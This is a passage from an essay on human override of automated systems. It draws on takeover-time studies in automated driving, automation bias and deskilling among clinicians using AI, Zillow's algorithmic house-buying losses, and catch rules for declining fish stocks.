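Drivers usually have less time to recover than pilots do. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies, most of them in simulators. Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to make their first action after a takeover request or a hazard, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took considerably longer.

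Many of these experiments forced people to hurry, but Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people to take control of a simulated car at 70 miles per hour with no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those reading. The slowest takeover took nearly 26 seconds. The ten seconds that UN Regulation No. 157 guarantees would therefore be enough for most drivers, but not all.

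Taking the controls does not restore steady driving immediately. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to steer steadily again. Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner, but they checked their surroundings less and braked more. A designer who measures only reaction time could mistake the shorter warning for an improvement.

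Participants in simulator studies know that something is likely to happen during the session, which probably speeds up their reactions. Someone who has commuted for a year without a takeover request has less reason to expect one. On the other hand, nobody in a simulator can be hurt, so some participants may react more slowly than they would on the road.

### Clinicians who get used to AI

People who use an automated system may trust it too much, and their own skills may also decline. Researchers have measured both of these separate problems in medicine.

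Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to classify with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong on purpose:

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
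| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the AI's suggestions were correct. A hospital that tested the arrangement only on those cases would conclude that it could rely on any of these radiologists. Even the very experienced ones missed more than half of the cases that needed an override. Wrong suggestions were much more common than they would be from a good system, which could have made participants more suspicious than they would be at work.

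The evidence for lost skill comes from four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors carried out without AI, some in the three months before AI was introduced and the rest in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

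This was not a randomised trial, so other things may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload or the kinds of patients they examined without AI. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when no software was marking suspicious spots for them, which would be easier to reverse. In either case, a hospital whose AI failed could not assume that its doctors would perform as well as they had before they used it.

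In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that the more reliable a machine is, the less practice people get at taking over when it fails, and that the cases left to them are the hard ones. Pilots are an extreme example. According to BEA, a pilot is unlikely to come close to a stall more than a few times in a career after initial training.

### Zillow's house purchases

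Zillow's first results outside the expected range were profits. From 2018, the US property website bought and resold houses through its Zillow Offers programme, so it had to forecast each house's sale price three to six months ahead. It had tested such forecasts on historical data and in simulations, and aimed to keep the average result within 2 percentage points of breaking even (Zillow, 2021).

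In the second quarter of 2021 the programme made 5.76% per house by its own measure. In November, Zillow (2021) told investors that it expected to lose 5–7% per house in the fourth quarter. On a $400,000 house, that is a change from a $23,000 profit to a loss of $20,000–28,000. The second-quarter result was already almost three times the upper limit of the target range. This was a sign that the forecasts were off, but the error was profitable and the company went on buying. A two-sided trigger like those in the fisheries agreements would have started a review then.

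Every month of delay was expensive because Zillow learned how accurate a forecast was only when it sold the house. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021), adding more than 6,600 to its stock before it knew what they would sell for.

Zillow's staff could intervene in its automated pricing, and investors suing the company say they did so in the wrong direction. According to the allegations summarised in a court order, *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), Zillow's offers originally came from an algorithm and pricing analysts. After the programme fell behind its competitors, purchasing managers allegedly raised the algorithm's prices by as much as 7% to buy more houses. Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed* adds the claim that the algorithm had been underestimating the rise in prices, which caused Zillow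 to miss its purchase target in June.

If this is true, managers were correcting one error in the forecasts shortly before the opposite error appeared. A 7% increase on every house would be enough to explain the whole expected loss, but the order doesn't establish how many houses were affected. The allegations remain untested, and Law360's *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc et al* reports that a judge has set the trial for September 2027.

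The market was unusual. Carlson (2021), in *What the rest of us can learn from Zillow's real estate stumbles*, notes that a national index of house prices rose by nearly 20% in the year to August 2021, the fastest rise in its history. Zillow's managers also said that their forecasts had been wrong in both directions by more than they had modelled as possible, which is good evidence that the errors were outside the tested range.

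The evidence that the record price rise caused the losses is weaker, because the alleged price increases and the owners' choices could also have contributed. According to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, half of its website's estimates for homes not on the market are wrong by more than 7.26%. An owner is more likely to accept an offer that is too high than one that is too low, so a buyer who relies on such estimates will tend to overpay even in a calm market. But that tendency would be fairly steady, so it can't easily explain a change from profit to loss within six months.

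Zillow shut the programme in November 2021 instead of adjusting the model again, on the grounds that similar surprises were bound to recur. The Real Deal (2022) put the year's loss on the programme at about $880 million and reported that 2,000 people lost their jobs. According to Zillow (2022), the remaining houses then sold faster and on better terms than the company had projected when it closed the programme.

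### How long a declining stock waits for a smaller catch

A fishery can take years to detect a problem, whereas Zillow took months. If southern bluefin tuna had failed to spawn in 2021, the yearly check would not have shown it until August 2025, and the formula could not have cut the total allowable catch until 2027. An override could have reduced the catch limit a year earlier, in 2026, but the four years before the check would still have been lost.

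An invented stock shows what such a delay can cost. Fisheries scientists often describe a stock's yearly growth as

growth = r × B × (1 − B/K)

where B is the biomass, K is the biomass without fishing, and r measures productivity. Let K be 1,000 and r be 0.2, with weights in thousands of tonnes. A stock of 500 then grows by 50 a year, and boats can take 50 indefinitely. Now suppose that warmer water halves r to 0.1. The stock can then sustain a catch of only 25. The table compares several rules, each of which starts with a catch of 50 unless someone intervenes at once:

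| Rule | Catch in year 10 | Stock after 10 years | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate override to 25 | 25 | 500 | Stable |
| Catch share shrinks in proportion to the stock | 29 | 376 | Settles at 333, with a catch of 22 |
| Catch falls by 5% a year | 32 | 339 | Stops falling after 17 years, at 311 |
| Always 10% of the stock | 34 | 329 | Keeps shrinking |
| Always 50 | 50 | 231 | Gone within 17 years |

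If the catch stays at 50 for four years, the stock falls to 399, and closing the fishery for about four years would restore it to 500. If the override comes after ten years, the closure would have to last about twelve years. Over those 22 years, boats would land 500,000 tonnes, compared with 550,000 under an immediate override. The difference in total catch is modest, but few fishing companies could survive twelve years without a catch. The example also assumes that the stock recovers as predicted, and a small stock is more exposed to a run of bad years.

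Changes in fish stock productivity are common. Bessell-Browne, Punt and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Climate Change Impacts Within Harvest Strategies*, cite an analysis of a global database in which 60% of stock assessments showed the number of young fish changing in ways that the size of the spawning stock did not explain. They expect climate change to violate key assumptions of most stock assessments and catch rules. Yet only about 2% of the 1,200 assessments in one review accounted for environmental or ecosystem effects.

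### Can a cautious rule do without an override?

The second row of the table supports the view that a well-designed rule may not need an override. Productivity halves in that example and nobody notices. But the rule sets the catch at 10% of the stock when the stock is 500, 8% when it is 400, and so on, so the catch falls faster than the stock until it matches the stock's growth. The catch settles at 89% of the largest the stock could now sustain. Always taking 10% would fail, because the stock is no longer productive enough to support that share at any size.

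Bessell-Browne and colleagues cite a review of simulations of American catch rules. It found that rules that reduce fishing when biomass falls below a threshold may be better than others at preventing overfishing while maintaining catches and profits, both when the climate becomes more variable and when it changes steadily. Rules that respond directly to temperature or other environmental data need far more information but perform only slightly better than simpler ones. The relationship between temperature and fish numbers can also break down as the climate changes, which would leave a rule that relies on it outside its tested range.

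CCSBT's fifteen years without an override fit this argument. Its formula reacts slowly, but the stock changes slowly too, and the fish live long enough for later data to correct an early mistake.

However, built-in caution depends on an accurate index. If fishing boats in the example become 2% more efficient each year and the rule relies on their catch rate, the stock falls to 334 after ten years instead of 376, and it keeps falling. Climate change can cause similar errors when fish move out of the area a survey covers, or when boats follow them. The rule must also allow large enough cuts, but limits on yearly cuts often prevent this. The limit of 5% per three-year period for South Pacific albacore is much tighter than the 5% a year in the table.

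Some changes happen too fast for a catch rule to keep up. Bessell-Browne and colleagues cite research linking a marine heatwave to the deaths of more than 10 billion snow crabs in the eastern Bering Sea. A rule that uses last year's survey would base the catch on crabs that had since died, however cautious its formula. Leaving enough fish in the sea to absorb such a loss would mean lower catches in ordinary years, which led Butterworth to prefer a less cautious formula with more overrides.
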